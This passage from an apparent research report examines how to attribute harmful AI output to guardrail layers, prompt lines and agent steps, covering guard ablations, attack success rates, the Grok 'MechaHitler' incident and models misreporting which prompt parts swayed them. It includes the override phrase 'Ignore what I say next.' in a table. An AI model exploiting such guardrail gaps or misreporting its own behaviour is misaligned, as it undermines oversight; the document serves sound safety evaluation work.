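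The researchers also replaced the judge's verdicts with random ones that were "malicious" just as often. On the main prompts, the benchmark showed a significant loss for all 200 random versions. On 2,003 independent prompts, it did so for only 9 of 200, because Llama Guard 3 was barely better than chance on the borderline cases there. An auditor who gets a result like that learns that the tests can't distinguish the judge from random verdicts, but not whether the judge, the tests or the release rule is responsible.

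Developers can run these comparisons as an automatic check whenever they change a cascade. In a trial with planted faults, one fault was a release rule that never released anything. The automatic check detected it in all 42 versions of the cascade. A check for a significant fall in overall performance detected it in 20, and monitoring the judge's accuracy detected it in none, since the judge was working normally. For faults inside the judge, monitoring its accuracy worked better.

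### How far the results reach

The bound follows logically from its assumptions, so it holds for any cascade that meets them. It is less clear how often judges in real cascades have so little influence. The detailed measurements come from one gateway, whose builders also chose which experiments to run. They disclose this, say they report every run, and have released the records.

The researchers' own software generated 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts in the main benchmark. On independent prompts, the gateway blocked only 31.2 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked 18.0 per cent of harmless prompts, so the main benchmark overstates its performance. The independent prompts also gave the judge a far more balanced set of inputs, about 44 per cent of them attacks. Even so, the transplanted classifier changed no decisions, because the release rule still blocked every harmless prompt that the classifier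 correctly identified.

The researchers also found some evidence in the code of SafeHarness, another team's published defence in which a language model examines only inputs that match a suspicious pattern. The code flags every such input before the model answers, so the model's verdict can't affect the flag. The verdict can still change the text that the agent receives, but the researchers did not run the whole system to measure that effect.

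They also examined how evaluations of 19 layered defences measured what each part contributed. Sixteen evaluations removed parts or tested them in isolation, and five tried a different model in one of the layers. None replaced a layer with one that always gives the same verdict, and none reported what proportion of the inputs reaching a later layer were attacks. Only one fully stated what happened to a layer's inputs when that layer was switched off. The sample came from keyword searches, not a systematic review, but it suggests that published ablations of cascades often leave out information readers need to interpret them.

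### Credit for overlap

When researchers add layers one at a time, each layer's measured contribution depends on the order. Suppose an input guard and an output guard would each stop 50 of 100 attacks, including 40 that both would stop. If researchers add the input guard first, it appears to stop 50 and the output guard only 10. If they reverse the order, the figures swap, because the first layer gets the credit for every attack that both could stop.

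Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) present DeepResearchGuard in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*. It checks an AI research assistant at four stages: the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the final report. They measured how often the assistant successfully defended against unsafe material as they added each guard.

| Guards in force | Defence success rate | Gain in percentage points |
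|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | – |
| Input | 45.06% | 12.65 |
| Input and plan | 48.43% | 3.37 |
| Input, plan and research | 50.12% | 1.69 |
| All four | 53.73% | 3.61 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the safety gains occur at the input stage. The input guard accounts for 59 per cent of the total gain when the guards are added in this order, but they tested no other order. If the output guard could have caught many of the same requests, adding it first would have given it a much larger share. An early guard still has a practical advantage, because a request stopped at the start uses no research time.

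They also tried different models as the guard, which is a form of transplant. Using GPT-5 instead of o4-mini raised the success rate by 8.80 points to 62.53 per cent, slightly more than the 8.67 points gained from adding the plan, research and output guards together. But GPT-5 replaced o4-mini at every stage, so the test doesn't show where it helped.

Removing layers one at a time from a complete system has the opposite bias, because overlapping layers can each look useless, as C and P did under the but-for test. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) report enough in *SAFESHIELD* to see this. They sent 400 harmful prompts to a small language model with checks on its input and output, and then removed each check separately and both together.

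| Checks in force | Attack success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 0.25% | 1 |
| Output only | 6.75% | 27 |
| Input only | 0.25% | 1 |
| Neither | 16.5% | 66 |

Removing the output check from the full system did not change the number of successful attacks, so a one-at-a-time ablation would give it no credit. But without the input check, the output check reduced successful attacks from 66 to 27. The Shapley value averages each check's effect over both orders in which the checks can be added, and so credits the input check with preventing 45.5 attacks and the output check with 19.5.

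In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues recorded the input check's verdict but stopped the system from acting on it, which has the same effect as fixing the verdict at "admit". The system then intercepted 54.0 per cent of 200 harmful requests, down from 81.5 per cent, while its treatment of harmless requests hardly changed. Allowing the input check to halt requests therefore added 27.5 percentage points to the interception rate, with the remaining checks still running.

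### Testing every combination

When a guardrail has only a few layers, researchers can test every combination, so they don't have to choose an order. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that protects groups of AI agents with three kinds of check. Local checks examine what each agent reads and does. Structural checks apply fixed rules, such as which agents may contact each other. Semantic checks use a language model to decide whether a message's content suits the agent's role.

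Across six benchmarks, attacks on agents running GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded at these rates:

| Checks in force | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Local | 7.8% |
| Structural | 26.4% |
| Semantic | 21.7% |
| Local and structural | 7.7% |
| Local and semantic | 5.1% |
| Structural and semantic | 22.0% |
| All three | 4.8% |

The semantic checks reduce attack success by 5.4 points if they come first, but by only 2.7 points if they follow the local checks alone. The local checks contribute between 16.6 and 19.3 points, depending on the order. Averaged over all six orders, the local checks contribute about 18 points, the semantic checks 4 and the structural checks 0.3. The order matters less here than in SAFESHIELD, because the local checks contribute by far the most in every order. The structural checks' contribution is too small to distinguish from chance, since the margin of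 error on the attack success rate with no checks is 1.1 points.

These averages also depend on the mix of attacks. Over a third of the test cases come from a benchmark of attacks that make a model waste effort on irrelevant reasoning, and the local checks reduced the success of those attacks from 34.5 per cent to zero. On ACIArena, a benchmark of attacks that spread between agents, the local checks alone reduced attack success only from 24.0 to 23.8 per cent, while adding the semantic checks reduced it to 12.0 per cent. If a company's agents mostly exchange messages with one another, the semantic checks' second place overall is a poor reason to drop them.

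### Predicting a stack from its parts

Testing every combination soon becomes too expensive, so it is tempting to test each layer alone and calculate how they will perform together. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that examine the same input:

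joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If both rates are 10 per cent and ρ is 0.5, the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. Adding the second layer lowers the failure rate by 4.5 percentage points, instead of the 9 points it would if the layers failed independently.

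Measuring ρ is difficult because attackers adapt to each defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests, running a separate automated attack against each safeguard. They predicted that a stack would fail on exactly the requests that had defeated each of its safeguards individually. When they attacked the stacks, five had enough failures for a useful comparison, and all five failed more often than predicted. The gap was 10 percentage points for a stack of six safeguards and about 7 to 9 points for four pairs.

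Chance may explain part of the gap. Even with no safeguard in place, two runs of the same attack succeeded on slightly different sets of requests. A request can therefore drop out of the prediction because one of six separate attacks failed by chance, even though an attack on the whole stack would succeed. Whatever its cause, the gap is a reason to test the full stack that will run. The prediction was also too low for harmless requests. The stack was expected to wrongly refuse 60 per cent of them, but it refused 83 per cent.

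### The model behind the guard

The model that a guardrail protects can also refuse harmful requests, so a 90 per cent refusal rate for the whole system under attack doesn't show whether the guard or the model was responsible. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When the guard blocks, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so counting those messages gives the guard's refusals, and the rest come from the model.

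In tests of 100 disguised harmful prompts each, a guard that read the prompts as sent blocked 28 to 30, and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard's share of the refusals was 41 to 45 per cent. When the evaluators showed the guard the plain request behind each disguise, which no deployed guard would have, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99 per cent. In a third setting, the harmful request was in a part of the input that the guard did not read, so its share was zero. The three settings would look identical in a results table that listed only the defence, the model and the benchmark.

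These shares divide up the refusals but do not measure how much harm the guard prevented. Because the guard acts first, its share includes prompts that the model would have refused anyway. To measure prevention, Zhang and colleagues compared attack success with and without the guard. When the guard read the prompts as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 per cent of them but lowered attack success by only 9 to 20 percentage points.

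Whether a guardrail helps can depend on the model it protects. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate simulated safety-critical control rooms. In one configuration, switching on a full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points for agents running GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points for agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests that the guardrails respond mainly to structured actions and that Claude more often wrote harmful content as ordinary prose. That could explain why the guardrails didn't help Claude, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them on.

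A guard's verdicts can also change because of components that have no safety role. Many assistants retrieve documents and add them to the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as guards on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five harmless passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages reversed an average of 10.9 per cent of the verdicts on questions, and 72 per cent of these reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For verdicts on answers, the reversal rate was 8.4 per cent, and in a hand-checked sample of 150 of those reversals, 64 per cent were for the worse.

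If the pharmacy measured its guard on bare questions and later began adding drug leaflets to them, the measurement might no longer hold. Ablating the guard alone would not reveal its interaction with the retrieved text.

### What a layer-by-layer audit would report

An audit of the pharmacy's cascade would report how many decisions change when engineers alter each layer. For any layer that sees only selected inputs, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend reporting how many of those inputs are attacks, how many the layer can release, what happened to them when the layer was off, and the results with its verdict fixed each way. When two layers overlap, the auditor should also report the results with both removed.

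With those figures, the pharmacy could tell whether to improve its judge, its release rules or an earlier filter. It would not learn why the teenager received a dangerous dose, because the figures describe a set of test prompts, and a layer that determines the outcome for few of those prompts may still have determined it in the teenager's case. The pharmacy would also need to measure the figures again whenever it changed the assistant's model or the documents the assistant retrieves.

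## Tracing harmful output to lines of a prompt

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized that Friday and, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's existing ones. The outdated instructions stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X the next afternoon.

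xAI's full statement, which the website *groks instructies* reposted, lists eleven added instructions. Some look harmless, such as an instruction to reply in the language of the post. After "multiple ablations and experiments", xAI's engineers named three lines as responsible:

- The "offend" line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The "tone" line told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in its reply.
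- The "human" line told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values. They also led it to reinforce whatever earlier posts in a thread had expressed, including hate speech.

### Where to place the cause

xAI could have named a cause at several levels, each of which suggests a different repair.

| Candidate cause | Repair it suggests |
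|---|---|
| The code update | Review changes to the software that assembles the prompt |
| The three lines | Delete or rewrite them |
| The instructions they overrode | State that core values take priority over being engaging |
| The model | Train it to refuse hateful requests whatever the tone of the thread |

All four could be but-for causes of the same post. xAI said that the root cause was independent of the underlying model, and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. This suggests that the model alone was not enough to cause the harm, but it could still have been a cause, just as rule D was in the pharmacy without being enough alone. The other services may also have differed from Grok on X in more than their instructions, since they did not have to reply to threads of hostile posts. Musk's comment that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" sounds more like a criticism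 of the model.

Another possible cause was already in place when the old lines returned. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend to include not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This instruction might have combined with the three lines or partly substituted for the "offend" line.

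xAI's repair does not settle the matter. The company deleted all eleven added instructions and simulated the threads that had set off the offensive replies, to confirm that it had solved the problem. But according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, it also removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. If xAI made both changes before the simulation, a clean result would not show which one mattered.

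Some outside evidence suggests that both the prompt and the model influence Grok's politics. The New York Times tested how Grok's answers changed as xAI edited its instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. But Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

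Deleting the lines also left other causes of similar output in place. Within days a newer model, Grok 4, was calling itself "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about the earlier incident.

### What the ablations could have shown

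xAI published no results for individual lines or combinations of lines, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the three lines did harm separately or only together. Suppose Grok posted 12 hateful replies per thousand with all three lines in force, and the other eight added lines had no effect. The table gives three invented patterns that would all fit this total.

| Lines in force | Separate effects | All three needed | Any one enough |
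|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Any two | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| All three | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Removing one line from the full set would prevent 4 hateful replies per thousand in the first pattern, 12 in the second and none in the third. In the second pattern, where all three lines are needed to cause the harm, xAI could have stopped it by deleting any one of them. In the other two, it would have had to delete all three. Publishing the rates for all eight combinations of lines would have shown which pattern held, but publishing the Shapley values would not, because each line's value is 4 in every pattern.

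Some of the eight lines that xAI did not name may also have been harmful. One told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which resembles the "offend" line. A weak line can appear to do nothing while a stronger line with the same effect is in force. xAI avoided this problem by deleting the whole set, but a developer who removed only the lines that an ablation had identified could leave a harmful line in the prompt.

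### Designing a test

To attribute output to instructions, an engineer first has to decide what counts as one instruction. The unit can be a single word, as in *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which uses Shapley values to measure how each of 100 adjectives in a prompt affects a model's accuracy. It can also be larger, as in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), which divides the instructions that support an AI agent into five components and tests all 32 combinations.

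The second study found 183 violations of submodularity, the property that a component adds less as the set it joins grows. An engineer who builds a prompt by repeatedly adding whichever component helps most may therefore miss the best combination. The interference between components also reversed when the model changed from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion, so an engineer can't assume results carry over to another model.

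Choosing how much of a prompt to remove at a time can be awkward, as with Grok's instructions. The "tone" line has two sentences, and the second is "Reflect that in your response." If an engineer deletes only the first, "that" no longer refers to the tone of the post. The "human" line contains three requests: to sound human, to be engaging and not to repeat information. Removing the whole line would not show which of them caused trouble.

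The engineer must then choose a baseline for each removed line. Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and brings the neighbouring lines together, so the engineer might replace it with neutral text of the same length. For an accidental update like xAI's, the natural baseline is the prompt from the day before the update.

The outcome needs a numerical measure, which for Grok could be the proportion of replies classified as hateful by reviewers who don't know which lines were in force. Replaying the threads that went wrong helps to explain those posts, but it would exaggerate how often the lines cause harm in ordinary use.

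Finally, the engineer has to sample each prompt repeatedly because the replies vary. If 1 per cent of replies are hateful, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. At 1,000 replies per combination, testing every combination of the three named lines takes 8,000 replies, and testing every combination of all eleven lines takes about two million.

### Shapley values when answers vary

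Random answers also weaken the usual argument for the Shapley value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that the shares may no longer add up to the harm, which violates the efficiency condition.

Suppose a prompt has two lines, A and B, and a hateful reply scores 1. The formulas for the two Shapley values are:

- A's value = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)]
- B's value = ½ × [v(B) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(A)]

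When the engineer adds these together, v(A) and v(B) normally cancel out, leaving v(A, B) − v(none). But v(A) appears in both formulas, and an engineer who queries the model afresh for each may get two different answers. For example, the reply might always be hateful with both lines and never hateful with B alone or with neither. With A alone, it might be hateful when the engineer calculates A's share and harmless when the engineer calculates B's. A's share is then 1 and B's is ½, so the shares sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

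Naudot and colleagues compare four methods. Caching stores the result for each combination of lines and reuses it wherever that combination appears in the calculation. The sliding window calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring lines while leaving the rest in place, then moves along one line and averages the results. The last column gives the number of model calls for ten lines, assuming one answer per call and a three-line window that reuses its own results.

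| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, cached answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Removing one line at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The "yes" entries for fresh answers are weaker guarantees than they seem. When answers are random, even a useless line will usually have a measured effect that is not exactly zero, so it will receive a small share. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that they do not claim such exact results are likely.

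If the engineer caches only one answer per combination, an unusual answer affects every calculation that uses it, and the total doesn't show how much the model's answers vary. It is better to average many answers for each combination and cache the average. The shares then add up to the measured change in the harm rate, and the engineer can report a margin of error for each share.

Naudot and colleagues also tested the methods on gpt-4.1-mini, asking it to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. They treated each symptom as a unit and scored each answer by its similarity to the answer for the full list. As the number of symptoms changed, cached values stayed closest to the Shapley values from fresh answers. Removing one symptom at a time gave the least stable results, and the stability of a window of three was in between. This was a small test on one model, and the Shapley values they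 used as the standard were subject to chance.

### Exact values for four parts of a prompt

An engineer who can read the model's probability for each possible answer can avoid sampling. Valencia-Clavijo (2025) used such probabilities in *Anchors in the Machine* to study anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence a later estimate. In a typical prompt, a wheel has stopped at 10 or 65. The model is then asked whether some group of countries makes up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and to estimate the actual percentage.

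Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four fields: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the number. Four fields have only 16 subsets, so Valencia-Clavijo could test them all and calculate exact Banzhaf values. The tests covered six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and ten questions. Five questions used the numbers 10 and 65, and five used other pairs that also differed by 55.

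For each answer from 0 to 100 per cent, the study measured how much adding the number changed that answer's log probability, averaged over the eight subsets of the other fields. It then averaged the results over all 101 answers.

A higher number usually raised the model's estimate. The median difference between estimates with 10 and with 65 was 7.17 percentage points across the six models. But the Banzhaf values did not always rise with the estimate. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher number often raised the estimate while its average contribution fell.

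That is possible because the two figures measure different things. The estimate rises when probability shifts from low answers to high ones, whereas the Banzhaf figure weights all 101 answers equally. An engineer who wants to explain a harm should therefore calculate the values from a measure of that harm, such as the probability of a hateful reply, rather than from a general measure of how much the output changed.

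Replacing part of a prompt with an empty string can also break the surrounding sentences. In this study, when the number is removed, the model reads that the wheel "landed on" nothing, followed by a question about whether a percentage is larger or smaller than nothing. Some of the number's measured contribution may come from completing these sentences.

### Regression on thousands of prompts

When a prompt has more components, an engineer can fit a regression to estimate how much each one adds to a score. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) applied this to the sum "3+2=" in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. Each prompt could begin with one of seven short texts or none, followed by any selection from ten worked examples, five right and five wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

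The score was the probability that the model's next word would be "5", divided by the same probability for the bare sum. The basic regression has the form

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

where each x is 1 if a component is present and 0 if it is absent, and each β is the component's average effect. The table shows some of the estimates.

| Component | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
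| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| A single underscore | −0.020 | −0.231 |
| "2+3=5" | +0.228 | +0.127 |
| "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |

All five wrong examples lowered the score in both models. The instructions had less predictable effects. Telling GPT-OSS-20B to act as a maths expert did slightly more damage than telling it to ignore what followed. The meaningless underscore also had a small but statistically significant effect on that model, so filler text may not be a neutral replacement for a deleted line.

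The regression explained 72 per cent of the variation in Mistral's scores and 76 per cent in GPT-OSS's. Its coefficients also correlated strongly with the components' Shapley values (0.969 for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS). This is expected, because when researchers test every combination of on/off components equally often, each coefficient equals the component's Banzhaf value, which is its average effect over all settings of the others. Regression is practical because an engineer can also fit it to a sample of the combinations.

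A regression that fits well on average can still be wrong about a particular prompt. The score for the bare sum is 1 by definition, but the basic regression predicts 1.604 for Mistral and 3.324 for GPT-OSS. An investigator trying to explain Grok's posts would have the same problem, since the posts all came from one version of the prompt but the coefficients average over thousands of versions.

Adding terms for interactions between examples raised the explained variation to about 85 per cent for Mistral and 80 per cent for GPT-OSS. With every possible interaction included, the coefficients would be Harsanyi dividends. In a second version that kept only statistically significant terms, most interactions between two wrong examples were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), so a second wrong example tended to do less damage than its separate effect would suggest.

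Lauziere and colleagues used a very simple task and measured only the next word. Their method would also work on longer replies that a reviewer marks as harmful or harmless, but the engineer would then need repeated samples for each prompt.

### Asking the model

Asking the model which instruction was responsible would take much less work, but its answer may be wrong. According to Czopek, Grok's explanation on 8 July was that its posts were "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". After investigating, xAI later attributed the posts to the added instructions instead of the model.

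*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can answer such questions. In its component-attribution test, another model divides a prompt into three parts. The researchers remove each part in turn and measure its flip rate, which is how often an answer to the shortened prompt disagrees with an answer to the full prompt. They show the tested model the full prompt and ask which part, if removed, would most change its answer. The correct choice is the part with the highest flip rate.

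One example prompt contains a word problem about how many hours two people need to complete a 360-piece puzzle at a combined rate of six pieces a minute. It also contains an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 did not follow that instruction and answered "1" all five times.

| Part removed | Five answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |
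| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.0 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

When Zeng and colleagues asked Claude which part of the prompt mattered most, it chose the instruction to give a smaller number, which had made no difference. It seems to have picked the instruction that looked most likely to distort an answer. Human investigators could easily make the same mistake. The "offend" line is the most suspicious of Grok's three lines, but only the unpublished ablation results could show whether it had more effect than the "tone" line.

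Models can also overestimate how well they would resist a misleading addition. Zeng and colleagues gave three models a sum whose answer was 623, then added a false note that pointed to 622. The note changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7's in 3. When asked in a separate conversation whether the note would change their answer, all three answered no.

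Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 100 examples each, the average score on component attribution was 0.812. Rewording the question left it between 0.787 and 0.820. That is high for a choice among three options, but the scoring is generous. By default, the model answers each prompt only once, so parts can tie for the highest flip rate. Any tied part counts as correct, so every choice is correct when no removal changes the answer.

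Zeng and colleagues correct for this with a skill score, which subtracts the score a model would get by always choosing the same best option. A skill of 0 means the model's reports are no better than that fixed guess. The table gives the skill of three open models on component attribution, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate reports.

| Model | Before training | Trained on this task | Trained on many self-report tasks |
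|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.026 | −0.003 | −0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.030 | +0.074 | +0.041 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +0.137 | +0.102 |

Training helped GPT-OSS most, while Llama still did slightly worse than the fixed guess. Some of the improvement on the wider set of tasks came from learning to answer in the required format. Zeng and colleagues used Shapley values to separate this effect from that of more accurate reports, to which they attributed 38 per cent of GPT-OSS's overall gain, 45 per cent of Llama's and 88 per cent of Qwen's.

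A model may report accurately on its own behaviour without any special access to its reasoning. On a related task, predicting how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. Since models don't consistently have an advantage in predicting themselves, an investigator might do as well to ask a stronger model.

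Zeng and colleagues recommend checking self-reports against experiments before acting on them. With eleven lines and a limited budget, a self-report could still save time by helping the engineer choose which lines to remove first, provided the engineer also tests some of the lines the model did not mention.

### A line-by-line audit of the pharmacy

Rule D is a line in the pharmacy assistant's prompt, so an auditor could test it this way. The auditor would report how often the assistant drafts a dangerous dose with D in the prompt, with D deleted, and with D reworded, and how many replies each rate is based on. If the assistant often drafted exact doses even without D, the pharmacy would learn that deleting the line was not enough.

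The audit would miss rules C and P because they are in the output check, not the prompt. It would not show who added D or which software update activated it. It also could not show what the assistant would have drafted for the teenager on that occasion without D, since a new sample shows only what the assistant tends to do.

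## Tracing a failed run to an agent or a step

The software around AI agents usually records each message, tool call and result, so investigators often have good evidence of what happened in a run. The log of a failed run may contain a hundred such steps by several agents, and an investigator wants to know which agent or step caused the failure.

### The earliest decisive error

The usual definition of this task comes from Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The investigator looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and holds the agent that took that step responsible. In effect, this applies the but-for test to one step at a time, with a correct action as the baseline, and selects the earliest step if several are but-for causes.

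*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a run from the benchmark in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the tenth film in that ranking, *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Correcting the count at step 19 would also have rescued the run, but the rule picks step 16 because it came first.

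The definition fails when a run contains two errors that would each have spoiled the result. The run still fails if only one is corrected, so no step qualifies, just as neither C nor P passed the but-for test. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles joint errors by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This works if a partly correct answer earns partial credit. But when the outcome is all or nothing, correcting either error alone doesn't reduce the failure, so the method still can't single out a step.

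### Scores on the benchmarks

The benchmark contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, software assembled a new team of agents for the task. A fixed team called Magentic-One produced the other 58, which tend to be much longer. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best early accuracy in naming the exact step was about 14 per cent.

The three original methods found the labelled step about as often as random guessing. In these methods, a language model reads the whole log at once, reads it step by step, or narrows it down by halves. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report that the methods found the labelled step in 16 to 18 per cent of the runs by assembled teams and 5 to 7 per cent of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 19 and 4 per cent for choosing a step at random. *Structural Baselines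 Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes crediting a method only for its improvement over the best rule that ignores the log's content, such as always naming the last step.

Later methods do much better than chance. Deng and colleagues have a language model map which steps use which earlier information, then follow suspected errors along the map. Liao and colleagues do something similar and also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's internal activations as it reads the log. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar signals but trains without labelled steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks recent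 models directly which step was to blame.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the labelled step. The combined column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their number of runs.

| Method | Assembled teams | Magentic-One | Combined | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, as tested by Jin and colleagues | 16.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 25.7 |
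| Jin and colleagues | 45.4 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 91.4 |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6 | 34.5 | 43.5 | – |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0 | 32.8 | 44.6 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each group | 52.4 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Deng and colleagues | – | – | 52.7 | 80.3 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because some teams tested on part of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with 63 and 28 runs. If so, one run changes the second score by 3.6 points. Their best models were GPT-5.6 Terra for the assembled teams and Claude Opus 4.8 for Magentic-One. *RecordRoute* (November 2026) reported gains over two earlier trained methods on three benchmarks.

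Failures are still hard to trace in long runs, where an investigator most needs help. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' method was only 17.2 per cent accurate, though it did better than every method they compared it with.

### How researchers made the labels

The scores on Who&When measure agreement with experts who read the logs. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the benchmark defines a decisive error by what would have happened after a correction, but that its annotators judged this by inspection, without correcting the step and running the agents again.

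Models can disagree about which step caused a failure. To build their training set, Jin and colleagues asked three leading models to name the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, about half, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People settled the remaining 384.

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, has more reliable labels. Jin and colleagues replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted an error, and let the agents continue. They kept the run only if the error turned success into failure. The resulting 12,326 failed runs are each labelled with the step where the error was inserted. *AgenTracer* similarly used replay and inserted faults to make labels for training.

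But inserted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones. Jin and colleagues' method scored 91.4 per cent on Who&When Pro after training on 5,006 other runs from it, but 41.6 per cent on the original benchmark, where they trained it on natural failures. Part of the gap is due to length, since the text runs in Who&When Pro average about six steps and a random choice finds the right step a quarter of the time. Accuracy on real failures will probably still be closer to the lower figure.

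### Why later steps attract suspicion

The step that looks worst is often a consequence of an earlier error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues show a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. The failed attempts are easier to notice than the click.

The method scores each step for signs of error, then adds part of the scores of later steps that depend on it. Suppose the click scores 3 and two failed retries score 4 and 5. On these scores alone, the second retry looks most suspicious. If both retries depend equally on the click and not on each other, the click gains half their average score and ends at 3 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.25, the highest of the three. Holland's bucket brigade similarly passed credit back along a chain of rules, so that earlier rules shared credit for later results.

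A model can explain a failure convincingly and still choose the wrong step. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tested models on failures of agents that work with text, images and other media. With coding tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.9 out of 100 for how well the evidence supported its account of how an error spread, but 39.3 for locating the original error and 2.9 for identifying which event led to which.

A model's activations may also contain useful information that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the labelled step in 47.6 per cent of runs by assembled teams, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best of three ways of prompting the same model. The classifier learned from labelled runs, so some of its advantage may come from the labels.

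### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method replaces judgement with an experiment. It treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each action depends on what the agent has seen so far, and tests one step at a time:

1. Restore what the agent saw just before the step, keeping every earlier action as recorded.
2. Have the same model decide the step again, without suggesting an answer.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with the agents making all later decisions afresh.
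4. Repeat this many times and record how often the outcome is bad.
5. Compare that rate with the recorded run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The repetitions are necessary because a model can decide differently each time. Redrawing a decision also means the investigator doesn't have to specify the correct action. For other questions, the investigator can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model.

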